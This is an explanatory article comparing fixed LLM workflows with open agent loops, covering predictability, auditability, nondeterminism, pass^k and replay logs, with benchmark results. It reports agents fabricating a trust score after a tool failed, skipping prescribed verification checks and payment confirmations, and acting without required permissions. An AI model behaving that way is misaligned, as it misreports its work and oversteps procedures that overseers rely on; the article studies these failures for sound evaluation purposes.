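# Predictability, testing and auditability of fixed workflows and open agent loops

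## Fixed workflows, open agent loops and the argument for fixing the path

A fixed workflow and an open agent loop are two ways of organising software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. In a fixed workflow, developers write the possible sequences of steps in code before the system runs, and the model does the work inside some of those steps. In an open agent loop, the model picks each action, receives the result and decides when to stop. The choice matters most when someone outside the development team, such as a banking supervisor or a drug factory inspector, has to be satisfied with the system. Many engineers and researchers think that fixing the steps in code makes a system easier to predict, test, audit and certify. Others reply that a fixed path fails on cases its designers didn't anticipate, and that these failures can go unnoticed.

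### Language models, tool calls and control flow

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text a small piece at a time. For each piece, it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get answers that differ in wording and sometimes in substance.

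A model on its own can only write, so it needs tools to act. Tools are ordinary functions, such as a database query or a routine that sends email, which a developer describes to the model in text. *How tool use works*, developer documentation from the AI company Anthropic, explains that the model emits a structured request naming a tool and its inputs, the developer's code (or Anthropic's servers) runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. That exchange is a tool call. Hadley Wickham's *What is an agent?* (2026) gives a simple example in which a user asks what day it is, which the model cannot have learned in training. The model requests a function named "today", the program around the model runs it and sends back the date, and the model tells the user that it is Monday, June 1st.

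Control flow is the rule that determines which step of a program runs next. Programmers normally write that rule themselves, as sequences, branches ("if the amount is over the limit, do this") and loops ("repeat until the list is empty"). A model can determine the next step instead, simply by making repeated tool calls. Wickham's next example has two tools, one that lists the files in a folder and one that deletes a file, and an instruction to delete all the CSV files. The model requests the list, finds two CSV files among five names, requests two deletions and reports that it has finished. The model produced this sequence without anyone writing code for "list once, then delete twice", and a folder with nine CSV files would have led to a different sequence.

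### Who chooses the next step

The common names for the two designs come from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. It defines workflows as "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths" (an LLM is a large language model) and agents as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they offer predictability and consistency, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

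People have never used "agent" and "workflow" uniformly. The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", provided that the loop has a stopping condition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, including one that an agent manages, so the word "fixed" in "fixed workflow" is needed to exclude those that an agent manages.

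Will Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes a job that a company ran first with a model in control and then with code in control. Staff posted links to proposed code changes in a chat channel for colleagues to review, and Larson wanted the merged ones marked so that reviewers could skip them. At first, a model did this from a short prompt, with tools for reading the channel and checking each change. This worked well, but the model sometimes marked changes that hadn't been merged, and no one reviewed them. Larson then added a setting that lets a Python script coordinate the work, using the same tools and calling a model where needed. Larson gives no error counts, and the company still starts every new workflow with the model in control, rewriting in code those that prove unreliable or slow. But the task and tools stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the change in control flow.

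The difference between workflows and agents is one of degree, however. *What are agents?*, a page from Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, grades systems by how much the model's output affects the program. At the lowest level, the output has no effect on the program's flow. At successively higher levels, it settles an if/else switch, picks which function to run, and decides whether a loop continues. At the highest level, it can start other agents or write new tools. *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026) bases a similar scale on who decides what each step outputs, which step comes next, and which steps are available. Even Anthropic's two categories overlap. One of the patterns it lists as a workflow has a central model break the task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand, while code commonly stops an agent after a maximum number of turns. According to Microsoft's developer documentation,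 most production systems combine the two designs.

"Autonomy", the usual word for this scale, also refers to a separate question of what a system may do without a person's involvement. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) contrasts an automation that saves a model's draft email reply with one that sends the reply immediately. Both can follow equally rigid steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* bases its whole scale on the user's role, from operator through approver to observer. So a system can follow a fixed path unsupervised, and one that chooses its own path can still need a person's approval for every action.

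### A disputed card payment, handled two ways

Suppose a bank lets customers dispute a card payment by writing in and explaining what went wrong.

In the fixed version, a model reads the claim and fills in a form: the amount, the merchant's country, and whether the customer attached evidence. Code then takes three yes/no decisions in series:

- If the amount is over a limit, a manager reviews the claim.
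- If the merchant is foreign, the system runs a currency check.
- If evidence is missing, the system sends the customer a document request.

Each detour rejoins the main path, and every claim ends with settlement. Three yes/no decisions allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences of steps. A small claim against a local shop with the receipt attached takes the shortest sequence. A large claim against a foreign merchant with no papers takes all three detours, always in the same order. The model cannot add a step, skip settlement or change the order, but it can influence which detours a claim takes. If it reads 4,000 as 400, the claim may never reach the manager. This influence puts this version one level above the bottom of Hugging Face's scale.

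In the agent version, the model receives the claim, the bank's written policy, and six tools. It can look up the transaction, read the customer's earlier disputes, check an exchange rate, ask the customer for a document, send the case to a manager, or settle the claim. Code restricts the model to these tools and to ten calls, but the model chooses which calls to make and in what order. It might ask for a document first, look up the same transaction twice, or settle at once. The written policy can require a manager's review above the limit, and a good model will usually comply, but the requirement is only an instruction in the prompt, whereas the fixed version enforces it with a branch in the program.

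### Five properties

People who prefer fixed workflows tend to cite several advantages together, all of them separate from whether the answer is right. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four models written business procedures to follow. On one set of tasks, based on know-your-customer checks, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came without the model using any of the prescribed verification tools, when it had the whole procedure in its prompt. An accuracy score counts those answers as successes, but a bank that has to show it carried out the checks could not do so.

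Predictability is how well someone can say, before a run, what the system will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it more broadly, as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators such as performance and safety. In the fixed dispute process, a clerk who knows the three facts on the form can name the steps in advance. If the model also writes a summary for the manager, the wording may differ each time the same claim is processed, so a predictable path does not guarantee reproducible text.

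A process is reproducible if the same input gives the same result when it is run again. A reproducible process can still be unpredictable. For example, a program that shuffles cards from a stored starting number deals the same order every time, but nobody could tell that order by looking at the number before the first deal.

*Maintainability*, a summary of part of the software quality standard ISO/IEC 25010, defines testability as how effectively and efficiently people can set test criteria for a system and then run the tests. A function that multiplies an amount by an exchange rate is among the easiest software to test. But if it keeps no log, an auditor can't establish a year later which conversions it made.

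*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against set standards. The paper distinguishes this from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how the system reaches its decisions), but grants that both help an auditor. *Statement 4* of an Australian government standard for AI describes auditability more practically, as the ability to trace and inspect decisions and processes. The agent version of the dispute process could be auditable in this sense if it wrote every call and every result to a log that nobody can alter. An auditor could then follow a run from start to finish, even though no one could have predicted it.

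A system is fit for certification if an independent body can confirm that it meets stated requirements. The *Glossary of terms* from NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, treats such a "conformity assessment" as narrower than an audit. Verma and colleagues explain that in the European Union, biometric systems such as face recognition need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates. A requirement can be a maximum error rate, which a face-recognition system can meet even if nobody can predict which face it will get wrong next.

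### The argument and the objection

The case for fixed workflows ties these properties together. In premises, it runs as follows.

1. In a fixed workflow, the designers write down every possible sequence of steps before the run.
2. Engineers can list what stands in writing, test it, and prove statements about it.
3. Anyone who holds the record of a run can compare it with what the designers wrote.
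4. Certifiers approve what a developer can specify, test and hold constant.
5. So fixed workflows are easier to assure than open agent loops.

NTIA defines assuring a system as providing justified confidence that it works in context, both in a trustworthy way and as its makers claim. The argument for fixing the path only compares fixed workflows with open agent loops, so it doesn't establish whether any particular fixed workflow is good enough.

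*LLM-as-Code* (2026) draws the sharpest contrast between steps written in advance and steps that a model chooses. It argues that a model asked what to do next draws the step from a probability distribution, so the right step is never guaranteed, however likely it is. It therefore considers giving a model control of loops and branches a category error that more capable models would not fix. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) puts the control flow in a source-code "blueprint" that auditors can read to check compliance and developers can inspect when a run fails. With an agent, they would have to sample many runs instead. The paper reports a 96.0% reduction in constraint violations and, based on a controlled comparison, attributes the gains to enforcement by code rather than to fuller instructions.

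Schabert and Peters offer a working design for comparing a run with the plan. A server gives the model one step at a time and moves on only after the model reports a result, so every run leaves a series of step records to compare with the procedure. The premise about certifiers has a parallel in regulated software development, which relies on defined states, rules and approvals. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose letting a model's output vary in this setting, but only within bounds that developers set before execution, and with a check before any result enters the official state of the software.

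*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which describes a system for assigning customs codes to goods, cites practitioners who find that fixed stages give lower variance and easier debugging when a task's stages are stable and known in advance. The objection to fixing the path starts with tasks that do not meet this condition.

1. Designers do not foresee every case.
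2. When a case arrives that nobody foresaw, the code still sends it down one of the existing branches.
3. So a path that has earned its assurance can end in a wrong result that nobody notices.

Hugging Face uses a website for surfing trips to show when a fixed workflow is enough and when it isn't. The site's designers expect two kinds of request, so they build a search bar for one and a contact form for the other. If those fit every query, Hugging Face advises developers to "just code everything", which it says gives a 100% reliable system. But neither route was built for a customer who writes that a forgotten passport may delay their arrival from Monday to Wednesday, and asks about surfing on Tuesday morning with cancellation insurance. OpenAI makes the same point about payment fraud, comparing a traditional rules engine to a checklist and an agent to a seasoned investigator, who can spot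 suspicious activity that breaks no clear-cut rule.

Some advocates of fixed steps accept part of this. Schabert and Peters write that a model given a procedure one step at a time can no longer compensate for errors in the procedure. They cite research on human organisations in which strict checklists made work more consistent but left workers less able to catch mistakes in the checklist. *Blueprint First, Model Second* acknowledges that general-purpose agents remain better for open-ended tasks.

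Ou warns that hard-coded paths "break the first time the input shifts". A program that stops with an error at least gets someone's attention, so the more serious objection is to paths that keep running and produce the wrong result. Suppose two holders of a joint account each dispute the same payment to a local shop, a day apart, and each attaches the receipt. Both claims are under the limit, involve a domestic merchant and include the evidence, so they pass all three of the code's checks and go to settlement. If nobody built in a check for duplicates, the bank refunds the payment twice, and both records show a normal run. The agent in the other version has a tool for reading earlier disputes and might have found the first claim, but it might also have settled the second without looking.

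## Knowing in advance which steps will run

The clerk in the card-dispute example can predict the path of a run, meaning which steps it will take. Predicting the answer means knowing in advance what the system will conclude, and a fixed workflow makes that possible only for steps that ordinary code carries out.

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares two versions of a system that translates old COBOL business programs into Python. Code fixes the order of tools, checks and retries in one version, and the model chooses the order in the other. Both use the same models, prompts and tools. In the fixed version, the same inputs and system state always lead to the same sequence of tool calls, and only the translation varies. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 91.0% of the fixed runs produced a program that ran without errors and passed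 every test, so about one run in eleven followed the planned steps but produced a faulty program. The model-controlled version did slightly better, at 93.7%. The fixed version did slightly better among the weakest runs, where 96.2% of a program's test outputs matched the original's at the fifth percentile, against 95.8% for the model-controlled version.

### Written procedures, delivered whole or in steps

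Companies write down much of their routine work as standard operating procedures. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) is a standard set of test tasks based on procedures that experts wrote for work such as classifying dangerous goods, registering patients and verifying business customers. A model generated the tools and test data, and experts checked them. The tools are mock-ups that return a stored result for each call. With models up to Claude Opus 4.5, the best success rate ranged from 57% on business verification to 100% on patient registration.

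Agents do not always follow these procedures. In a test of the first version of *SOP-Bench* by Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025), one procedure required the agent to call a function that computes a user's trust score. When the function failed, the agent made up a number between 0 and 100 and continued.

Schabert and Peters used 13 of the benchmark's domains to test whether controlling the order of steps makes an agent more predictable. They first rewrote each procedure with exact tool names, decision thresholds and the keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY, which internet standards use to separate requirements from recommendations. They then compared an open agent loop, in which the model received the whole procedure in its prompt, with a setup in which their server released the steps one at a time.

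The 15,475 trials used four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ministral 3 8B is small, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5 are large, and Kimi K2.5 was the most capable of the four. Each model attempted each task once per condition. The server fixes the order of the instructions, but the model still picks the tool calls within a step, so this design leaves more to the model than Lwin and Kumar's pipeline does.

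### Three measures on ten made-up cases

Suppose a procedure for approving a business customer calls for four tools: a company register, a list of owners, a sanctions list and a bank account check. An agent handles ten applications.

Process adherence is the share of trials in which the model called at least half of the expected tools. If C is the set of tools it called and N the set it should have called, then

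coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|,

and a trial counts as adherent when coverage is at least 0.5. An agent that consults only the register and the sanctions list scores 2/4 and passes. One that consults only the register scores 1/4 and fails. If eight of the ten trials pass, adherence is 80%.

Path consistency is the share of adherent trials that follow the most common sequence of tool calls, which Schabert and Peters call the dominant sequence. Suppose five of the eight adherent trials check the register, owners, sanctions list and bank account in that order, two check the owners before the register, and one stops after the sanctions list. There are then three distinct sequences, and path consistency is 5/8, or 62.5%.

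The grounded success rate is the share of all trials that are both correct and adherent. Suppose seven of the ten answers are correct, but one of the seven came from an agent that had looked only at the register. Raw success is 70% and grounded success is 60%. That one answer is ungrounded, which means it is right although the agent skipped the work that should have supported it. Ungrounded answers make up 10% of the trials but 14% of the correct answers. Schabert and Peters report both kinds of percentage, and their most striking figures are shares of correct answers.

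### What changed when the server set the order

The table covers twelve domains. Schabert and Peters left a thirteenth, video annotation, out of these measures because it branches so widely. Each arrow goes from the value with the whole procedure in the prompt to the value with one step at a time. Changes in success are in percentage points.

| Model | Adherence | Path consistency | Ungrounded answers with whole procedure (share of trials) | Change in raw success | Change in grounded success |
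|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 4.5% | +2.3 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 3.1% | −2.5 | +0.4 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 2.1% | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 2.3% | −3.8 | −1.7 |

Adherence rose for every model, and ungrounded answers fell to 0.2–0.3% of trials. The effect was largest in the know-your-business (business verification) domain, where the ungrounded share of each model's correct answers fell from 31–49% to 0–8%. Schabert and Peters say these ungrounded answers were reached without a single prescribed check, but they count any trial that used fewer than half of the expected tools as ungrounded.

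In this domain, DeepSeek answered 73 of 90 tasks correctly with the whole procedure, but only 37 of those answers were grounded in the checks. With steps, it answered 35 correctly, all of them grounded. A bank that must carry out the checks would therefore lose almost nothing by switching DeepSeek to steps, but a firm that only wanted correct answers would lose more than half of them. Kimi's grounded answers rose from 37 to 54 with steps.

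The results for the path are more mixed. When given the whole procedure, Ministral produced an average of 20 distinct tool sequences per domain, and Kimi produced 6.6. Steps reduced the variety for the three capable models, and GLM went from six sequences to one on dangerous goods. But Ministral's variety grew, from 44 sequences to 85 on video classification. The gains in path consistency for Ministral and Kimi were small enough to be due to chance. A supervisor could therefore rely on Ministral to go through the procedure, but still couldn't predict which calls it would make.

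Some of this variety is legitimate. Each model ran each task only once per condition, so the sequences come from different cases, and a branching procedure should send different cases down different paths. On the customer-service and email procedures, path consistency stayed between 21% and 37% even with steps, which Schabert and Peters attribute to legitimate branching. Path consistency would be even lower for the fixed card-dispute workflow, at 12.5%, if claims spread evenly over its eight possible sequences, although code determines every one of them.

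So a low score doesn't prove that a system is unpredictable. Running the same case many times would separate the model's own variation from differences between cases. *GraphACM* (2026) refines this by comparing only the actions an agent takes from equivalent states across repeated runs of one task.

### The price of the steps

The three capable models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of raw accuracy on average, but the changes in individual domains were much larger. Averaged across the four models, grounded success fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14.0 on the harder of two procedures for detecting referral fraud. Both procedures have decision trees, and Schabert and Peters attribute the drops to the model's inability to look ahead to later steps. The biggest gain, 39.8 points, was in detecting fake web traffic, where Ministral and DeepSeek had grounded success rates of only 6% and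 9% with the whole procedure. These domain figures are based on as few as 30 tasks per model and condition and have no margins of error.

Delivering the steps one at a time also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, because the system sent the whole conversation so far to the model again at every step. The experiment didn't use prompt caching, which saves a model from reprocessing text it has already received and would have cut this cost.

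A fixed path is usually cheaper when code sets the order of steps, because there are no model calls to pay for in choosing the next one. In Lwin and Kumar's experiment, the model-controlled version used up to 3.5 times as many tokens, the pieces of text for which model providers charge. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compares a conventional automation script with an autonomous agent that produced the same healthcare reports. The two were equally reliable, but the script was more predictable on repeated runs. Each report cost $0.030 with the script and $0.187 with the agent. The process ran on a single web portal with a fairly stable interface, and a script should do best in those conditions.

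### How well the experiment supports the premise

Schabert and Peters acknowledge that the fall in ungrounded answers is partly built into the design. The server withholds each step until the model has reported on the previous one, so a model can hardly skip to the end. That suits anyone who wants enforcement, but it means that much of the fall confirms that the server worked and is little evidence of how models behave when they are free to skip steps.

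The adherence measure is a bigger problem. A trial passes if the model calls half of the expected tools, in any order and with any inputs, even if it ignores what they return. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the effect reversed for two models. With steps, GLM's adherence fell from 87% to 84% and Kimi's from 89% to 83%.

They argue that the stricter test is unreliable because SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each task needs. When they inferred the list from correct whole-procedure trials, step-by-step delivery looked worse, and when they inferred it from correct step-by-step trials, whole-procedure delivery looked worse by a similar margin. They conclude that the fall in ungrounded answers is robust for Ministral but depends on the measure for the other three models. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether capable models execute a procedure more completely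 when they receive it in steps.

Rewriting the procedures may also have led the model to take shortcuts. In a preliminary study with DeepSeek, 0.3% of correct answers were ungrounded when the model had the original, informal procedures. After the rewriting, the figure was 5.1%, while raw success rose from 60.8% to 82.6%. Exact thresholds apparently let the model infer the answer without calling the tools. *LLM-as-Code* warns that, past a certain point, each rule added to a prompt competes with the others for the model's attention, but here more exact rules improved the answers while also increasing shortcuts. Schabert and Peters didn't test the informal procedures delivered in steps, so they can't separate the effect of the steps from that of the rewriting. The step condition also included extra instructions, such as treating an empty tool result as a success.

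The tools were mock-ups, so no call timed out, hit a usage limit or returned data in a changed format. All three happen with real services, so a path that looks fixed in the benchmark would need branches to handle them.

Schabert and Peters concede that a model working step by step can't compensate for errors. One of two examples from their own trials is warehouse inspection, a fourteenth domain that they excluded after finding that its barcode tool contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. When DeepSeek worked step by step, it relied on the tool and scored 45%. When it was given the whole procedure, it scored 57% because it ignored the tool and read the barcode result directly from the input data.

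A customer-service procedure had an error of this kind because it checked whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether staff had already resolved it. In pilot runs, this put the stepwise version 14 points behind the whole-prompt version. The step records revealed the error, and swapping the two checks cut the gap to 4 points.

### Other measurements of skipped steps

In 2026, several other groups looked for agents that reach the right result by the wrong route. They all found some, at very different rates.

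Huang, Chua and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, tested 18 models in a payment system where several agents hand work to one another. Across 90,000 runs, they compared the actual handovers with the expected ones. A payment should involve ten handovers, including a return to the customer for confirmation. Ten models sometimes skipped the confirmation, and the other eight never did. Judging by its published score, GPT-4.1 skipped it in only four or five of 1,250 payment runs, and all of its payments still counted as successes.

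Every hidden deviation took the same shortcut. Direct requests such as "Process my payment" triggered it, so the deviation was predictable once someone had found the shortcut. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, had clean records, which suggests that a model doesn't necessarily deviate when it helps choose the steps. However, the procedure was simple, and code enforced a few of the routing decisions.

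Even when agents succeed, they break procedural rules more often on harder tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. They achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921, most often by acting without a necessary permission. The share of successful runs with a violation rose from 11% in the lightest scenarios to 45% in the hardest. More capable models evidently still have this problem. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, and broke a rule in 36% of those successful runs.

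Some violations matter more than others, though. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports 11 cases in which an agent did arithmetic in its text instead of calling a mandatory calculator. In one, it correctly wrote that $248 + $259 = $507. Of the 723 violations in the runs with perfect outcome scores, 449 consisted of sending the user a message and calling a tool at the same time. An auditor would care far more about a missing permission than about either of these.

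Developers can also prevent shortcuts while letting the model choose its own path, by restricting its tools or rejecting certain answers. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to open files one at a time but also gave them a tool that could process the files in bulk. All six models ignored the instruction every time. When Shin removed the bulk tool, compliance rose to about 75%. The models were older ones, and the zero rate probably depended heavily on the set-up, but the change shows how much the available tools affect compliance. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reports Roh and Han's (2026) finding that agents often answered without reading the passages they had retrieved, and that a rule rejecting such answers raised accuracy.

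In *AgentOrch*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence against committing to a path early. They gave models 650 business procedures with 3,220 variants. In one condition, the model wrote a complete workflow before seeing the inputs, and code then ran it without calling the model again. In the other, the model worked in an open loop. The open loop was more accurate for every model, although the gap shrank from 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning.

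In this experiment, however, a model wrote the fixed workflow, and the benchmark took its correct results from existing business workflows that were also fixed. The gap therefore measures how well models plan ahead. It doesn't show whether an agent would outperform a workflow that engineers wrote and tested. Many of the models' workflows also failed before doing anything, because a tool's inputs had the wrong form or a step referred to a result that didn't exist. When Liu and colleagues let models revise their workflows after seeing how they ran, 92.6% of the improvement across three models came from turning invalid workflows into valid ones. A program could have found all of those initial faults before the first step ran, because the whole workflow was already written.

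## Reproducing a run

Schabert and Peters ran each task only once per condition, so they couldn't measure reproducibility. The term can mean identical output, where the same input gives the same text and actions, as some regulators of drug manufacturing require. It can also mean consistent quality, where the system succeeds every time even if the wording and path vary. A third meaning is replay, which re-creates a past run from its recorded inputs and outputs without calling the model again. A system can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a dispute system that rejected every claim would have identical output but terrible quality, and an agent that never takes the same path twice can still leave a record that replays exactly.

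### Why the same request gets different answers

The most familiar source of variation is sampling, the random draw that picks each token. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens, in which the top one has a 64% chance at temperature 1, 87% at temperature 0.5 and 45% at temperature 2. The random numbers come from a deterministic routine that starts from a number called the seed, so two copies of a model with the same weights, context and seed produce the same text if their arithmetic also agrees. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory repeated runs produce the same text.

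In practice, the output still varies. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test in which an open-weight Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

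Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its long sums. The same batch gives the same result every time, but no user controls how many other people are sending requests. When the load changes the batch size, the model's probabilities shift very slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, that shift is enough to change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

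Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to rewrite the low-level routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation was slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds by default, 55 seconds with the new routines and 42 seconds after one of them was improved. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, adopted the approach. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34% after that work, down from about 62%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism slows down all the others, and in its test one such request cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. It proposes checking and redoing tokens only for the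 requests that need determinism.

Besides batching, hardware and caching can cause numerical differences between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips change the answers, especially for models that reason at length before answering. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) rules out batching by sending every request alone, and attributes the remaining differences to caching, because reusing stored work changes how many tokens the server computes at once.

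Most companies can't fix any of this because they rent the model from a provider. The provider may also update the model or the software that serves it, which can change an agent's behaviour even if its developers have changed nothing. Hydari and Iqbal note that, for this reason, some commercial services accept a seed but promise only best-effort determinism. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can at least keep the version constant.

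Tool results change too. A bank's agent may find a transaction pending on Monday and settled on Tuesday. Exchange rates move, colleagues edit policy documents, and services time out. Setting a random seed doesn't prevent these changes. To repeat a run, a tester has to freeze the tool results, using a database snapshot or stored results like those in SOP-Bench.

### How far a difference travels

Models in a fixed workflow, such as the one that reads the customer's letter in the dispute process, are as exposed to sampling, batching and updates as the model in the agent version. But in the fixed workflow, a difference in a model's output changes the next step only if it alters a value that a branch depends on. New wording in the manager's summary leaves the next step unchanged, and a misread amount can only send the claim down another of the eight written sequences.

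In an open loop, the model's output determines the next step. Hydari and Iqbal describe a support agent handling a refund dispute, where a few different tokens turn a request to look up the order into a request to escalate the case. In another example, a data agent searches for records whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. The tool then returns different records, which go into the model's next prompt, so the two runs' prompts differ from then on. The runs may still end with the same answer, but a small numerical difference on a server can lead to a different series of actions.

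### Multiplying the success rates of steps

A common argument against long agent runs uses a simple formula. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then the chance that they all succeed is

P(success) = pⁿ.

For ten steps, the formula gives about 0.90 with p = 0.99 and about 0.60 with p = 0.95. For twenty steps with p = 0.95, it gives about 0.36. The formula applies equally to a fixed workflow with ten model steps, so it is a reason to use fewer or better model steps, whether the workflow or the model determines their order.

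Multiplying the average success rate per step gives the wrong chance of completing a run when the steps aren't independent. Suppose half of a bank's disputes are routine and the model gets every step right, while in the other half each step has a 90% chance of success. The average step succeeds 95% of the time, which would imply a 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, chance of getting through ten steps. The actual chance is (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or about 0.67, because the errors are concentrated in the hard cases.

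The formula also treats every error as final. If an agent makes errors in 5% of its steps but detects and repairs four out of five of them, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of success over ten steps is back to about 0.90. In an open loop, the model can detect and repair errors after every tool result. A fixed workflow can recover only where its designers wrote a check or a retry, and neither design can easily reverse a refund that has already been sent.

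### Measuring consistency with pass^k

It is better to measure whole runs than to multiply guesses about steps. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced a score for this called pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"). It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

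pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work like programming, where tests can pick out the good attempt. The two can be very far apart. *AM-Bench* (2026) points out that two successes and one failure give a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of 0%.

Suppose two agents each handle ten disputes, four times each. Agent A gets five disputes right all four times and the other five wrong all four times. Agent B gets every dispute right twice and wrong twice. Both succeed in half of their runs, so each has a pass^1 of 50%. For pass^2, the five disputes A gets right each score C(4,2)/C(4,2) = 1 and the other five score 0, so A averages 50%. Each of B's disputes scores C(2,2)/C(4,2) = 1/6, so B averages about 17%. A bank could learn which disputes to keep away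 from A, but it couldn't tell which of B's refunds to trust because B is right only half the time on every dispute.

The table compares published scores with what the power formula would predict if every task were equally hard.

| Benchmark and model | Success in one run | k | Success in all k runs | One-run rate to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o (2024) | 61% | 8 | about 25% | 2% |
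| τ-knowledge banking, GPT-5.5 (2026) | 37.4% | 4 | 20.6% | 2% |
| CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 85.5% | 3 | 78.2% | 63% |

The banking row comes from *τ-knowledge*, a benchmark by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Its tasks require an agent to search 698 documents for the right procedures, including those for card disputes. When Sierra released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of tasks in one run and 9.3% in all four runs (pass^4). Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has since recorded 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max but does not report pass^4. The last row comes from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which tested 16 systems on 555 customer-management tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average.

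In every row, the agents were more consistent than the power formula predicts, because they succeed reliably on some tasks and fail reliably on others. Their results were still far from reproducible. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in the second and third rounds, yet 30 tasks changed outcome between them, 15 in each direction. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, found a larger effect. GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks in both of its runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. The pass rate can therefore stay the same while many individual results change, which matters to the customers affected.

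A low pass^k can also occur when an agent consistently fails the same tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash got 31% of one group of 48 tasks right in all three attempts and 54% in at least one. On another group of 18 tasks, it failed all three attempts at every task, although the attempts themselves still differed.

These scores measure consistent quality rather than identical output. In τ-bench, for instance, a second model plays the customer and words its messages differently each time. All the scores come from agents, so they don't show how much a fixed sequence of steps would help. Banerjee and colleagues had already partly confined their agents. A classifier based on the tested model sent each customer message to one area of work, and the agent could use only that area's tools to reply.

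### Replaying a recorded run

Replay avoids variation because it never calls the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system built around replay.

1. During the live run, the system saves every request to the model with its response, and every tool call with its result. It labels each request with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full text of the request, the model's name and the tool definitions.
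2. To replay the run, the program's code starts again from the beginning. When it reaches a model call, it computes the hash, finds the matching entry in the log and takes the saved response.
3. It treats tool calls the same way, so a replayed refund moves no money.
4. In strict mode, the system compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference.

The code itself has to be deterministic for this to work. If it reads the clock directly, for example, it will get a different time on replay and strict mode will flag the mismatch, so it has to take the time from the log instead.

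Replaying a run from its log does not require a fixed workflow. When an agent chooses its next action, that choice is a model response, so it is in the log and the replay follows it. In Nakajima's demonstration, an investigation of three companies for an investor, no script sets the order of the 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Repeated runs produced identical logs, but even the first run used stored responses. The result is therefore evidence that the replay machinery works, but not that repeated live runs would match.

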